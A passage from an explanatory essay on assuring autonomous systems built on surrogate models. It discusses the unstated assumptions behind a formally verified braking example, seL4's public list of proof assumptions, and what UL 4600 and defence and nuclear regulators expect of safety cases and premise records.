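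The printed tree makes it easy to see what the result depends on. The sensor and braking contracts are labelled "Assumed", and Vin and colleagues assign the braking contract a probability of 99%. The main contract also shows some of the plant model, listing limits on both cars' acceleration and a rule for how the gap between them changes. But the "Assumed" label has no reason or expiry date attached, and no node covers the simulator's accuracy. Vin and colleagues state in a footnote that their test results are sound for the simulated system, and they leave the difference between simulation and reality for later work.

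If the distance estimate were wrong in a tenth of the scenes that the tool didn't simulate, the bound would be up to 3.5 percentage points too high, which is more than the whole gain. A premise record behind each "Assumed" would let a reader judge how likely that is.

The paper also bears on Graydon's question about cost. Writing the proofs for the braking example by hand took a long time, but Claude Code wrote the proofs for a second example of similar complexity, a drone flying along a wall, in a few minutes. The tool generates the statements to prove, and the proof assistant Lean checks the proofs, so it would reject a wrong proof from an AI system. Formal arguments therefore take much less work to produce, but their assumptions can still be wrong.

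### seL4's published list

Few projects state their premises as openly as seL4, the verified operating-system kernel. In one sentence, Klein (2009) lists what the developers assumed to be correct (the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware) and adds, "we prove everything else". The project still has a public page for its assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*.

The list has become shorter because an automatic tool now verifies the output of the compiler and linker at moderate optimisation levels, so users no longer have to trust either program. People review the remaining low-level parts thoroughly by hand. The developers regard the list as a guide to where manual validation should concentrate, and they maintain that further work could, in theory, remove every item.

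The hardware entry has changed in a way that matters for surrogates. In an older version, Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, assumed that the hardware works "according to specification". On the current page, the assumption is that it works "as the formal model predicts". The new wording is more exact, because a chip could match its manual even if the formal model does not, and it is premise 2 in a different setting. Another entry requires users to run the hardware within its operating conditions, which correspond to the operating domain. The developers also warn that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't cover, which is the concern behind premise 1.

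Engineers with a surrogate proof could publish the same kind of page, but theirs would need more numbers. "The hardware works" is a usable assumption because a processor either executes an instruction correctly or it doesn't. No vehicle moves exactly as its surrogate predicts, so "the model is accurate" is usable only with an error bound and the region where that bound holds.

### What standards and regulators ask for

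UL 4600 is a safety standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It is built around a safety case (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023) and prescribes topics that the case has to address (UL, *Intent and key principles*). The scope statement describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add items to the standard's lists (GlobalSpec, *UL Standards & Engagement Evaluation of Autonomous Products UL 4600*). A team that uses a surrogate could add the seven premises to those lists.

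The standard also requires an independent assessor, who may work for the same company. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while the development team assesses its technical content. "Verified by tool X" is traceable because anyone can look up the tool's output, so the team itself has to ask whether that output is about the right object. The third edition also defines more precisely one kind of safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows whether part of the safety case still holds. The "check in operation" field of a premise record is a natural place for one.

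The UK defence standard that Graydon quotes calls for a case that covers the system's full life and includes data from its use. Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators set out similar expectations in their joint principles for AI, which Abeywickrama and colleagues summarise. The regulators expect assurance to continue from design through operation and later changes, and documentation to evolve with the system. A premise record with an expiry date and a list of events that would invalidate it would be a practical way to meet these expectations.

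In *Verification of the learned model*, the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy asks for evidence from testing, analysis of the model, or both, covering every defined operating scenario. It adds that all verification approaches have difficulty specifying and checking the assumptions about the environment that make a model usable.
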